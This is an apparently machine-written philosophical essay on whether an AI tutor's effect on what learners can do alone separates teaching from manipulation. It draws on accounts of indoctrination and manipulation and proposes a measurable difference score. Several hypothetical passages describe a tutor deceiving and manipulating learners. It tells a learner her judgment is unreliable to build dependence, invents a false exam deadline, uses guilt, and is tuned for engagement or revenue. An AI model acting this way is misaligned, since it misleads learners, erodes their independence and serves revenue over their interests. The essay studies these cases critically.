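# Learner independence as a test for telling teaching from manipulation in AI tutors

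## What the independence test asks of an AI tutor

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a person learn a subject through conversation. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Like a human teacher, an AI tutor changes what learners believe and how they solve problems. Schools, parents and regulators have to judge whether it is teaching learners or manipulating them. One proposal is to look at what learners can do once they stop using the tutor.

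Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, give the example of a student who asks a human mentor to solve a coding problem. The mentor walks through the solution step by step, and the student keeps coming back with new problems. Eventually the mentor sees that the student is learning only to rely on the help, and the two talk about practice and about persisting when a problem is hard. On this account, a good mentor keeps adjusting how much help to give and sometimes gives none.

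The independence test generalizes the mentor's worry. On this proposal, manipulation leaves a person more dependent on the influencer, while other kinds of influence leave them more able to reason without the influencer.

Much of the independence test's appeal is practical, because an examiner can apply it by closing the tutor and setting the learner a problem, without knowing anyone's intentions. Some accounts of manipulation depend on facts about the influencer that outsiders can rarely see. Radim Belohrad, one of the philosophers whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys, holds that a manipulator hides the intention behind the influence. A hidden intention is hard to establish in a human tutor, and with a language model it is unclear whose intention to look for. The model may have none in the ordinary sense, and the firm that trained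 it, the firm that turned it into a tutor and the school that bought it may each want something different.

The mentor's story is also a warning, because the student grew more reliant even though nothing the mentor did looks like manipulation. The mentor was honest, explained every step and gave the student what the student asked for. Whether a tutor builds reliance and whether it manipulates are therefore different questions, and evidence on one does not automatically answer the other. The UK Department for Education treats them separately in *Generative AI* (2026), its product safety standards for schools and colleges in England. In the section on cognitive development, it expects products to track and report when learners hand their thinking over to the system. The section on manipulation covers flattery, unjustified confidence, pressure to conform and designs that prolong use for engagement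 or revenue. The department adds that some of the cognitive development standards are also relevant to manipulation.

### The basic terms

A subtraction such as 5/6 − 1/3, one of the easier problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A teacher explains why the third has to become two sixths, lets the learner finish the problem, and then gives her 3/4 − 1/6 without comment. This is teaching in the plain sense, because the learner gets reasons she can check and a method she can use again.

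Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with a case in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to offer her. He might nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his advice. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation, usually as a criticism. Philosophers commonly distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they have not agreed on a definition that covers all of these tactics. An AI tutor would be using Irving's last tactic if a learner solved 5/6 − 1/3 correctly and it told her that her instincts about fractions were unreliable and that she had better check every answer with it from now on.

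Reliance means using the tutor for a piece of thinking instead of doing it oneself. For example, a learner who lets the tutor find the common denominator and then does the subtraction herself relies on the tutor for the denominator. The term is not meant as a criticism here. Few people would think worse of an engineer for relying on a calculator to do her arithmetic.

Assisted performance is how well a learner does with the tutor available, and unassisted performance is how well the same learner does without it. Someone might solve nine fraction problems out of ten with the tutor open and only five out of ten the next day with it closed. A school that looks only at work done with the tutor would overestimate what that student can do alone. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports an example from a course on mathematical proofs. Students randomly given earlier access to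 AI support earned higher homework scores while they had it, but there was no significant difference between the groups on a midterm exam without AI. Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem that help that improves today's work need not improve a student's ability to work alone. The exam results showed no sign that the help had done harm, but a teacher who saw only the homework scores would have reported progress that the exam did not confirm.

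AI tutors differ in how much of a solution they provide. An answer-giving assistant supplies full solutions on request. Liu and colleagues used one in their experiments, and a participant could type "answer?" to receive the solution. A guided tutor is designed to give hints and ask questions while holding back full solutions. Given 5/6 − 1/3, it might ask which denominator the two fractions could share. Khanmigo Lite, from the US educational non-profit Khan Academy, works roughly this way. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which University of Cambridge researchers compared it with human tutors and with web search. The labels "answer-giving" and "guided" refer to how a system is designed, and learners do not always use it accordingly. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' study reported that they had asked the answer-giving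 assistant mainly for hints or clarification.

Fading means gradually reducing help as the learner's skill grows. The tutor might work through the whole method on the first fraction problem, supply only the common denominator on the third, and just confirm the result by the tenth. Teachers often use the term scaffolding for both the tailored help and its gradual removal. The Cambridge researchers suggest that human teachers are better at scaffolding than tools such as Khanmigo Lite, partly because a teacher can read confusion or frustration in a student. This is their explanation of a pattern, which they did not test directly; their study measured effort, perceived difficulty and stress among 149 students in a single session.

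A tutor that guides learners with hints does not necessarily fade, or withdraw its help over time. A program might never give an answer but offer the same hint on the fortieth problem as on the first, and its learner may still be unable to start without that hint. This matters because the independence test is about what the learner can do without any help from a tutor, including hints.

### How companies build a tutor and earn from it

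A language-model tutor begins as a general model. A company trains the model on a very large body of text, then on sample answers and on judgments of its own answers, many of them from people, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. The company can then turn that assistant into a tutor just by writing instructions, which the model receives before the learner's first message. OpenAI built study mode, a guided tutor inside ChatGPT, this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy. It accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations because instructions are quick to revise, and it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The other way is to train the model further, as Google did with LearnLM, which researchers describe as "pedagogically fine-tuned" in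 Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). In the trial it covers, the British company Eedi used LearnLM to draft replies to pupils on its maths platform, and human tutors checked each draft before it went out.

As the Eedi case suggests, the company that trains the model and the company that runs the tutor may be different. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, calls businesses that build products on those models "operators". Operators can restrict or adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the operator's limits. Someone who wants to know why a tutor gives out answers so readily may therefore have to ask at least two companies.

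OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions, and in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) it announced that it would also test ads in the United States, on the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that the ads have since begun to appear, though not for users under 18 or customers on education plans. Those exemptions cover most schoolchildren but not American college students on free accounts, and OpenAI designed study mode with college students in mind.

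An incentive to build reliance could enter at any of these stages, even if nobody intends it. During training, people who judge answers immediately may rate a complete solution above a question that makes them do more of the work. An operator that compares two sets of instructions may keep the set that brings learners back more often. A subscriber who no longer needs the tutor may cancel, and advertising brings in money only while people keep visiting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that ads put a user's incentives somewhat at odds with the company's, a remark that Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) recalled when OpenAI changed course on advertising. Anthropic, for which Claude is central to commercial success, also warns that applications optimised for engagement can fail their users' long-term interests.

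None of this is evidence that any particular tutor makes its learners dependent. Time in use is also a poor measure of reliance, since a student who spends three hours working through hard problems may become more independent than one who spends ten minutes collecting answers. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If this is true, the company could still be optimising for something else, such as user approval, which could favour quick, full answers just as strongly as optimising for usage does.

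### What someone applying the test has to settle

Anthropic writes in its constitution that Claude should not foster excessive reliance on itself where this is not in a person's genuine interest, and it counts reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI offers study mode on every ChatGPT plan, but *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains how to turn it off and acknowledges that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. A school can learn from these two pages what the companies intend, but it still has to find out what happens to its own students.

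The first step is to decide which abilities count, because a mistake here undermines every later step. A pupil who is learning fractions ought to be able to subtract them alone. Perhaps she should also be able to spot an error in someone else's subtraction, or pick up the next topic without help. An examiner who has not decided this in advance can call almost any result a success.

The test may not track manipulation at all. The mentor built reliance without manipulating anybody, and Irving might make Tonya feel guilty enough to change her plans while leaving her judgment as good as before. If both descriptions are right, a tutor could fail the test without manipulating its learners, or pass it while manipulating them. Anyone who wants to use a test result as evidence of manipulation needs to resolve this first.

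Measuring a tutor's effect on learner independence requires testing students without the tutor. The results mean little without a comparison, for instance with similar learners who never had it. Most tutors stay available for the whole school year, so teachers also need signs of reliance they can observe while students are still using the tutor.

Learning outcomes look like a better goal for training a tutor than usage or approval. However, OpenAI concedes in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), written after a first trial of study mode, that test scores can miss a loss of persistence or motivation that accompanies a gain in short-term recall. A tutor trained on such scores could raise them and still leave its learners less willing to start a hard problem alone.

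## Stating the test: which abilities count and which reliance is acceptable

Philosophers of education debated a test similar to the independence test decades before anyone built an AI tutor, when they asked how teaching differs from indoctrination. Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher who helped shape that debate, described teaching as aiming at learning while respecting the student's capacity for independent judgment. Propaganda, conditioning and indoctrination also change what people believe, but they avoid engaging that judgment. A teacher in Scheffler's sense gives students her reasons and accepts their questions and objections.

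That account describes how a teacher should behave. Philosophers have tried to explain what goes wrong in indoctrination by looking at the content of the lesson, the teacher's method, the teacher's intention, or the outcome in the student.

### Four accounts of indoctrination

The popular content account of indoctrination has problems even for human teachers, and it is of little use for most AI tutors. On this account, which *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) sets out along with its rivals, teaching becomes indoctrination when the teacher presents an ideology as correct. A civics teacher who explains why democracy is just would then be indoctrinating her students, though few people would accuse her of it. Limiting the charge to false or unjustified ideologies helps little, because reasonable people disagree about which ones those are. An AI tutor that teaches fractions presents no ideology,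 but a learner could still finish a term unable to think about fractions without help.

Other philosophers define indoctrination by its method, which is to get students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally, for instance by penalising anyone who questions a lesson on the existence of God. Ranalli points out that a capable indoctrinator can supply arguments for the doctrine and rebuttals to its critics, so that students argue well and still seem indoctrinated. Good teachers also sometimes teach without debate, since children have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can debate anything. The point about arguments matters more for AI tutors, because a language model can generate reasons for almost any statement. A transcript full of explanations is weak evidence that the learner weighed them.

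I. A. Snook defined indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. By this definition, a teacher whose pupils turn dogmatic despite her efforts does not indoctrinate, but neither does one who makes them dogmatic through carelessness. *Another Look at Indoctrination* rejects intention as a necessary condition and faults the whole debate over content, method and intention for overlooking the learner's experience. Intentions are even harder to identify in institutions. Peterson (2008), in *Indoctrination in Education*, gives a chapter to whether schools themselves can indoctrinate. This raises the question of what it means for a school to intend something, and the same question arises for AI tutors.

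The outcome account avoids that puzzle. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, holds that indoctrinated students are marked by a "non-evidential style of belief", meaning that they lack the disposition to seek reasons and base their beliefs on them. Siegel is answering Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who also define indoctrination by its outcome but say that outcome is closed-mindedness. Their closed-minded person cannot or will not give due regard to reasons against a belief because she is too attached to its being true. Siegel agrees with them that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

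The outcome account is the closest precursor to the independence test. Applying it means checking whether, after the lessons, evidence can still change the student's mind, including evidence that her teacher was wrong. This doesn't require sorting subjects into doctrines and facts first.

The resemblance has limits, though. Callan and Arena exclude "credulity and intellectual sloth" from their account because, they argue, making students gullible or lazy is a different failing from closing their minds. Siegel accepts that these are different vices but replies that the exclusion assumes Callan and Arena's definition. His view fits AI tutors better. A learner who relies too heavily on a tutor is more likely to accept each answer without looking at the working than to defend a cherished belief. Accepting answers this way is a non-evidential style of belief even if her mind is open.

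Ranalli also defends his own account in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*. He traces closed-minded belief to "epistemically insulating content", which includes a warning that it is wrong to consider the alternatives seriously. A tutor would supply such content if it told a learner that only disloyal or foolish students check its answers against the textbook. Examiners can search transcripts for such remarks, so the account is a useful supplement to any measurement of what learners can do.

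A poor outcome does not show who caused it. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), by the philosopher Rebecca Taylor, criticises earlier outcome accounts for looking only at the indoctrinator and the person indoctrinated. In her account, people with authority throughout a system contribute to closed-mindedness, which threatens understanding as well as knowledge. An AI tutor is part of such a system. If pupils stop checking answers, the cause might be the way the tutor replies, a teacher who marks only the final answer, or a school that threw out the books pupils could have used to check.

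### The criterion as a difference

For an AI tutor, the outcome account needs a number that an examiner can calculate. The natural one is a difference, here called D:

D = average unassisted performance after the tutor − average unassisted performance under the comparison condition

Both averages come from the same kind of task. D is positive if the tutor left its learners more able than the comparison condition did, and negative if it left them less able.

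The value of D depends on what the pupils are compared with, as an invented example shows. Pupils average 8 out of 20 on a fractions test before using a tutor for a term, and 14 afterwards with the tutor closed. Similar pupils who spent the term on worksheets average 12, and similar pupils who had a good human teacher average 16. D is +6 against the pupils' earlier selves, +2 against the worksheets and −2 against the teacher. All three figures are correct, so a company could advertise the +6 while a teachers' union publicised the −2.

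D is also an average over pupils, so the 2-point lead over the worksheets could mean that half the pupils gained 6 points and the other half lost 2. The school should calculate D separately for the pupils who were already struggling, in case they are the ones who lost ground.

D measures a change in learner independence. It does not measure manipulation or how much learners relied on the tutor during the term. D can still be positive when learners relied on the tutor heavily, if they also practised enough alone.

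### Choosing the ability

The easiest ability to test is solving a problem the learner has practised. If the tutor taught 5/6 − 1/3, the examiner sets 5/6 − 1/3 or something very like it. The result is quick to mark and closely tied to what the tutor did. But a learner can pass by remembering the steps, so passing is weak evidence that she could solve a problem that looks different.

Transfer is harder to fake. The examiner might describe a jug that is five-sixths full, ask how much remains after someone pours out a third of a jug, and leave the learner to notice that this is a subtraction. Hadari and Koberda (2026) give a reason to care about the difference in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. They distinguish mathematical knowledge, the stock of results and their supporting arguments, from understanding, which they describe as grasping how ideas depend on one another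 clearly enough to question them. Although they are writing about research mathematics, the distinction also fits a ten-year-old who knows the rule for common denominators but not why thirds and sixths need one.

An examiner can go further and test whether the learner can learn a new topic alone, for instance by giving her an hour with a textbook page on multiplying fractions. This ability comes closest to what parents usually hope for from education. But the result also depends on her reading ability, her patience and what she did in other classes, so a fractions tutor may not be responsible for it.

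The remaining candidate is the ability to judge the tutor's own claims. Suppose the tutor says that 5/6 − 1/3 is 4/3, having subtracted the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A learner with some independence might notice that the answer is larger than the number she started with. In his discussion of open-mindedness, Siegel separates the willingness to revise a belief from competence in weighing the reasons for it. He draws on William Hare, who allowed that a person might argue fallaciously and still be open-minded if she was willing to withdraw the argument once somebody showed her the flaw. Pointing out the tutor's mistake and watching whether the learner changes her mind tests her willingness, so an examiner who wants to test competence has to leave the mistake in place and see whether she finds it.

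For a product sold as a tutor, transfer is a reasonable minimum, since few schools would pay for pupils to memorise particular answers. Every version of the test should also include the ability to judge the tutor's claims. Unlike the other abilities, which concern the subject, this one concerns the learner's relation to the tutor, and the outcome account of indoctrination singles it out. It also helps determine which other abilities a learner can reasonably give up.

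### Choosing the comparison, the time and the standard

Comparing learners with their earlier selves requires no second group and shows whether a child is getting better, which parents often ask. But children improve over a term for many reasons. A tutor that taught nothing could have a favorable D on this comparison because the pupils also had a mathematics teacher.

A comparison with learners who had no tutor deals with that problem and fits the wording of the independence test best, because the test is about what the influence itself leaves behind. The examiner still has to define "no tutor", since pupils without one may be doing worksheets, searching the web, asking an older sister or doing nothing, and D can change sign depending on which. The comparison should be with whatever the tutored learners would otherwise have been doing.

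When a school is considering replacing lessons with an AI tutor, the comparison is with a good human teacher, because that is what the learners would otherwise have had. This is the most demanding comparison, and it is fair to a product that takes up hours when a teacher was available, though some companies will disagree. In the invented case above, those pupils end the term 2 points worse off than they would have with the teacher. The same comparison would be unfair to a free program for people who have no teacher.

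The examiner should decide beforehand when to test, as well as which ability to test. A test on the day after the last session mostly measures what learners remember, so a tutor that drills the steps will do well on it. A test three months later shows what lasted, although other lessons will have affected the result by then. Testing too early can also underrate a tutor that gradually withdraws its help. A beginner halfway through a course may be unable to work alone, and that reliance is acceptable as long as the help eventually ends. A sensible time to test is when the learner will need the ability, such as at the start of the next course or in the first week of a job.

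Finally, someone has to decide whether learners must end up more able or only no less able. The independence test as originally worded requires "more able", so D must be above zero. That standard is right for anything that claims to teach, but too strict for a tool. A train timetable, for example, is acceptable even though it leaves its readers no better at reasoning about trains. For a coding assistant or a calculator, "no less able" is usually enough. In practice, this means that D must not fall below a negative margin that the examiner considers too small to matter, say half a point out of 20. A finding of no significant difference, such as the midterm result in the course on mathematical proofs, does not by itself show that D is above the margin, because a small loss can easily go undetected.

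A primary school and an engineering firm that had made all these choices might each write a criterion that would not make sense for the other. The school might require that, one term after pupils stop using the tutor, they do better on unfamiliar fraction problems than similar pupils who had the usual worksheets, and are no worse at spotting wrong answers, including the tutor's. The firm, if it were buying a coding assistant, might require only that its engineers are as good at finding faults in other people's code after six months as they were at the start.

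### When dependence on others is reasonable

The engineering firm's criterion lets its engineers lose some ability to write code from scratch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much people should be able to do alone, which philosophers have long disagreed about. Descartes and Locke thought that a person who used her natural reason carefully could take responsibility for her own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) reports a widespread view that both badly underestimated how much everyone depends on the intellectual work of others.

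John Hardwig made the best-known argument for accepting that dependence in 1985. Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a drug is safe. Her patient has none, but has good reasons to think the doctor does, including the doctor's training, her record and the colleagues who would notice a mistake. Hardwig argued that the patient's belief is then rational, even though the patient could not produce the evidence herself. Deferring is more rational than insisting on her own view, because she understands the pharmacology much less well and would be more likely to go wrong. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite Hardwig for the general point that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, then consider when people could reasonably extend this kind of trust to AI systems.

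If Hardwig is right, going to the doctor would count as a failure under an independence test that ruled out every loss of self-sufficiency. But his argument excuses less reliance on an AI tutor, because a pupil uses a fractions tutor to learn to do fractions, while a patient sees a doctor to get well, not to learn medicine. The argument also depends on the patient having good reasons to trust the doctor. A pupil may trust a tutor only because it writes fluently and the school provided it.

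Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a similar condition in its discussion of epistemic autonomy. Anthropic accepts that people can healthily depend on an AI system for information they cannot verify, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but this trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable and the trust is sensitive to that reliability. A tutor that is right about fractions 99 times in 100 meets the first requirement. But if an update made the tutor much worse and a learner went on believing it just as firmly, her trust did not depend on its reliability, and it was only by luck that she had been trusting a reliable tutor before the update.

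Philosophers of education have reached a compatible position by starting from the fact that people depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their responses. Some argue that a person can be intellectually autonomous while depending heavily on others, and some give up self-reliance as an aim of education. A third group would aim at responsibility, which requires a person to think intelligently about which sources, methods and evidence deserve her trust. On that view, a school can let pupils depend on a tutor for a great deal, but not for judging whether the tutor is any good.

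Even well-founded trust in a reliable source raises a worry about power. In political philosophy, republicans such as Philip Pettit understand freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere at will and the slave could not stop him. Applied to knowledge, this means that dependence becomes objectionable when a person can neither question the source nor replace it. An engineer's reliance on a calculator is acceptable because she can check a suspicious result by hand or use another calculator. A pupil is worse placed if her school has only one tutor, the tutor gives answers without reasons, and she has forgotten how to work from a book. Even if the tutor is excellent, whoever controls it could change what it teaches, and she would have no way to notice and no other source to use.

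The non-domination view adds something that D cannot measure, because two tutors with identical effects on their learners can leave them in very different positions. An examiner can find out whether learners can ask the tutor for its reasons, check those reasons, and continue with a different source the following week. Switching to a tutor that runs on the same underlying model is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since both may make the same mistakes. A right to leave also does little for a learner who cannot tell that she should. Marchal and colleagues include "robust falsifiability" among the properties they would require before people trust an AI system with knowledge, which fits the demand that users be able to question it.

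Applied rigidly, the view would make a village's only doctor objectionable. The usual remedy is to give patients access to second opinions, complaints procedures and a regulator. Schools can do the equivalent by keeping textbooks in the classroom and having a teacher check the tutor's work.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

None of this settles which abilities a particular person should keep. Under Anthropic's standard, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so much of that decision is hers. The company's example is someone who asks for a piece of code and might not want to learn how to write it. If she has said that she wants to become a better programmer, handing over the finished code may be poor help. Two people could therefore receive the same help, lose the same skill and have the same negative D, while only one has grounds for complaint.

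The words "on reflection" matter in this standard because a student's approval can change. A student with an essay due at midnight will happily approve of a tutor that writes it, but she may not approve when she thinks in the summer about what she wanted from her degree. User ratings collected at the end of the chat would record only her approval that night.

The hardest objection is that the tutor may also have shaped the learner's reflection. In the earlier example, a tutor wrongly told a learner that her instincts about fractions were unreliable. A month later she believes this, so if someone asks whether she endorses her reliance on the tutor, she sensibly says yes. The tutor's influence has therefore produced the approval that was supposed to excuse it. A milder version of the problem arises even when nobody says anything false. A student who has received full solutions for a year may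 never have found out what it is like to solve a hard problem alone, and so she cannot know what she is giving up.

The best reply is that the standard can rest on what the learner would think once she knew how her reliance came about, rather than on her present opinion. Anthropic's rule of thumb for detecting manipulation works well here. It is a warning sign if the influencer would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence, or expects the person to be upset on learning of it. An examiner can apply this by telling the learner what the tutor did, showing her what she can do without it, letting her work alone for a few weeks, and then asking again what she thinks of her reliance. By then, the learner who had lost faith in her instincts may find that they were right nine times out of ten, and the student who had only ever received solutions will have work of her own to compare them with.

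This treatment does not settle every case. If the influence has damaged the learner's ability to weigh evidence at all, she will explain away the nine correct answers as luck and ask for the tutor back. The outcome account explains why her endorsement should not count, since evidence can no longer change her mind. So the reply needs the condition that endorsement excuses reliance only when the learner can still judge the tutor's claims. An examiner can test that ability directly.

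The independence test supports a standard that was meant to limit it, but this is not circular because the two involve different abilities. Whether the learner's endorsement counts depends on her ability to judge the tutor. If it counts, it determines which other abilities she may leave to the tutor. Requiring an endorsement that nobody had influenced would be hopeless in any case, because parents and teachers shape everyone's judgment. As Ranalli observes, children take on even the principles of reasoning before they can examine them.

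The procedure is slow, and no company will carry it out for every user. A model deciding mid-conversation can only infer from a few messages what the person would endorse. An examiner working with a sample of learners can judge this considerably better.

### Adults who did not ask for a lesson, and children

The paternalism objection to designing AI systems around learner independence is strong when the learners are adults. If a woman asks for a spreadsheet formula so that she can send an invoice, and the assistant replies by asking what she has tried so far, she has reason to be annoyed, because someone else has decided that she ought to improve herself.

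Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and it notes that people commonly find paternalism and moralising disrespectful. When a user wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. In the spreadsheet case, the assistant can likewise offer to explain the formula, but it should provide the formula whether or not the user accepts. Anthropic also gives the example of a user who says that her boss will fire her if she cannot fix some code. It suggests that Claude might notice her stress, and a programming lesson at that moment would be a poor way to show concern.

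Respecting her wishes does not remove the designer's influence, because some behaviour has to be the default. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, examines the older debate about "nudges", which change what people do without changing their options. His main example is an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. A guided tutor that starts in hint mode and has an off switch works the same way. The designer could instead start with full answers and let users ask for hints, or make everybody choose before the first question. Koralus notes that a forced choice can also seem intrusive, and its wording may still push people one way.

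Defenders of nudging call it liberal because it removes no options. Koralus replies that each nudge still needs its own justification, one that considers the wider context, including whose ends the nudge serves. Giving hints by default is easy to justify in a product that people open to study, but hard to justify in a general assistant, where most people want something done. Koralus favours AI systems that ask questions and support open-ended inquiry, modelled on Socratic dialogue. This protects the autonomy of someone making a difficult decision, but for the woman with the invoice it would be following another person's idea of what is good for her.

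An adult's wishes carry less weight when other people depend on her ability. A student nurse might sincerely prefer, even after long reflection, never to learn dosage calculations. But her patients have an interest in whether she can do them when the system is down, and they take her qualification as evidence that she can. In professional training, the licensing body should therefore choose which abilities count, and the trainee's endorsement should decide only the rest.

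Children need separate treatment chiefly because the endorsement standard assumes an ability they are still acquiring. According to one argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, respect for students as rational beings requires educators to cultivate their rationality, at least enough for them to direct their own lives competently. A seven-year-old who would rather have the tutor do her subtraction is not yet exercising the judgment that makes an adult's preference binding. She also cannot know what she will want to do at twenty, and so much else depends on subtraction that not learning it would close off choices she has never heard of. Asking what she would endorse as an adult helps somewhat, but the tutor will have partly shaped the adult she becomes.

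The encyclopedia leaves open how much knowledge a person needs before she can direct her own life, so the duty to children does not settle what they should learn. The AI companies do not settle it either. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be over 18, but recognises that minors may still reach its models through other companies' products, and tells Claude to use sensible judgment when they do. Parents, teachers and whoever sets the curriculum have to decide which abilities a child must keep. A sixteen-year-old can reasonably have a say, and might be right, for example, that nobody needs to format a bibliography by hand.

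## Checking the test against cases of manipulation and honest help

Once a school has decided what its pupils should be able to do alone, it can test whether a tutor improves or harms that ability. A good result would also show that the tutor isn't manipulating pupils, if losing independence is part of what manipulation is. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but nearly all their accounts concern how an influence works on a person at the time, and they rarely discuss what the person can do a month later.

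### What the accounts of manipulation require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the natural idea that manipulation bypasses reason, the way people imagine subliminal advertising to work. That definition is too narrow, it argues, because none of Irving's tactics would switch off Tonya's reasoning completely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more workable version, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A tutor that always listed its owner's paid worksheets first would manipulate a learner in this sense if she had no easy way to notice the pattern. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though their targets can hardly miss them.

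The learner loses no independence in either version. The order of the list affects one choice of worksheet, and afterwards she can compare worksheets and subtract fractions as well as before.

A manipulator can give only good reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a man who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He prepares by giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that she can easily check, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin finds it plausible that the man was manipulating her the whole time, although he fully engaged her reasoning and some of her choices were better because of his advice. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor words some statistics so that a severely depressed patient makes the decision that the patient's own considered judgment supports. Gorin counts this as manipulation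 too, although it makes up for a weakness in the patient's reasoning.

Gorin later proposed, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". Massimo Renzo similarly holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Critics can fairly ask which reasons count, since what is good for a learner may differ from what she currently believes is good for her. Whichever reasons count, neither account requires the interference to last beyond the decision.

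Trickery accounts compare manipulation to deception but cover more than false beliefs. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulators as moving three "psychological levers" (belief, desire and emotion) away from their ideal settings. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the ones that matter to her decision, her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions fit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he hasn't deceived her about that, but he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than it should have.

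The shortfall that Noggle describes can last only a few hours. He also retells the story that B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when Skinner stepped towards the door, until they had conditioned him to lecture from the hallway. If the story is true, they manipulated him, but presumably he lost none of his knowledge of psychology. Anne Barnhill's version comes a little closer to the independence test, because she adds that the shortfall is typically not in the person's self-interest. Losing an ability usually harms a learner, but she can also be harmed without losing one, for example by buying a worksheet she does not need. Getting someone to believe that her own judgment is unreliable is one kind of trick that directly reduces her independence.

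Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has not convinced him, and refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so this is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. They call such pressure manipulation. Most philosophers who write about pressure consider it one form of manipulation among several. Such pressure need not reduce the patient's independence, since he can still competently judge that the drug is a bad idea.

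Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that these accounts are wrong to focus on what the manipulator intends. On his view, manipulators are careless about whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. A careful influencer chooses a method that reveals reasons, and would have chosen a different one if it had not. A teacher who explains common denominators with a drawing of a cake meets this standard if the drawing makes the point clear and she would have tried something else if it hadn't. A company that keeps the same drawing in its tutor only because pupils who see it stay longer does not meet the standard, even if the drawing is clear.

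Klenk sees no conceptual connection between manipulation and a loss of autonomy, but he expects manipulation often to lead to one, because someone who chooses a method for its effect gives the other person less opportunity to understand her situation and run her own affairs. On this view, lost independence is a common effect of manipulation, at least if running one's own affairs includes the abilities that an examiner of tutors would test.

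His account suits software better than most because it does not require a conscious intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase a chosen behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the site. The algorithm could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them. Some philosophers would say it manipulates only in a loose sense, and others would blame a designer who took too little care. For an AI tutor, asking whether the designers took enough care is more practical than asking about the model's intentions, because a school can ask the company how it chose between two versions of a message.

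A few philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree and lists features that make an influence more manipulative, including exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects she does not want. Lost independence could be one of those unwanted effects, and so could make the tutoring more manipulative. But on Cohen's view no single feature is necessary, so a tutor could manipulate learners even if they became more capable.

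### Applying the test to cases

Manipulation and honest help can each leave a learner more able or less able to work alone, which gives four combinations.

| | Learner ends up less able alone | Learner ends up more able alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The tutor convinces her that she cannot trust her own judgment | The tutor invents a deadline, and she practises |
| Honest help | A kind tutor openly does too much for her | The tutor explains an example and then helps less |

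The independence test best fits the case of a tutor that undermines a learner's trust in her own judgment, because she ends up checking everything with the tutor. Even here, an examiner could miss the damage. On a test without the tutor, she has to use her own judgment and may score as well as she ever did, but she is no longer willing to rely on that judgment when a tutor is available. Asking her how sure she is of each answer would reveal this, as would letting her choose which answers to have checked.

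In the false deadline case, a tutor tells a learner that her exam is on Friday when it is three weeks away. She works through forty problems she would otherwise have skipped. At the end of term she does better on unfamiliar problems than similar pupils who had worksheets, so D is positive. The tutor could get the same result by telling her that she is letting her parents down. The lie gives her a false belief and the guilt puts pressure on her, but in both cases she does something sensible for a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar example, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and improves her ability to reflect critically.

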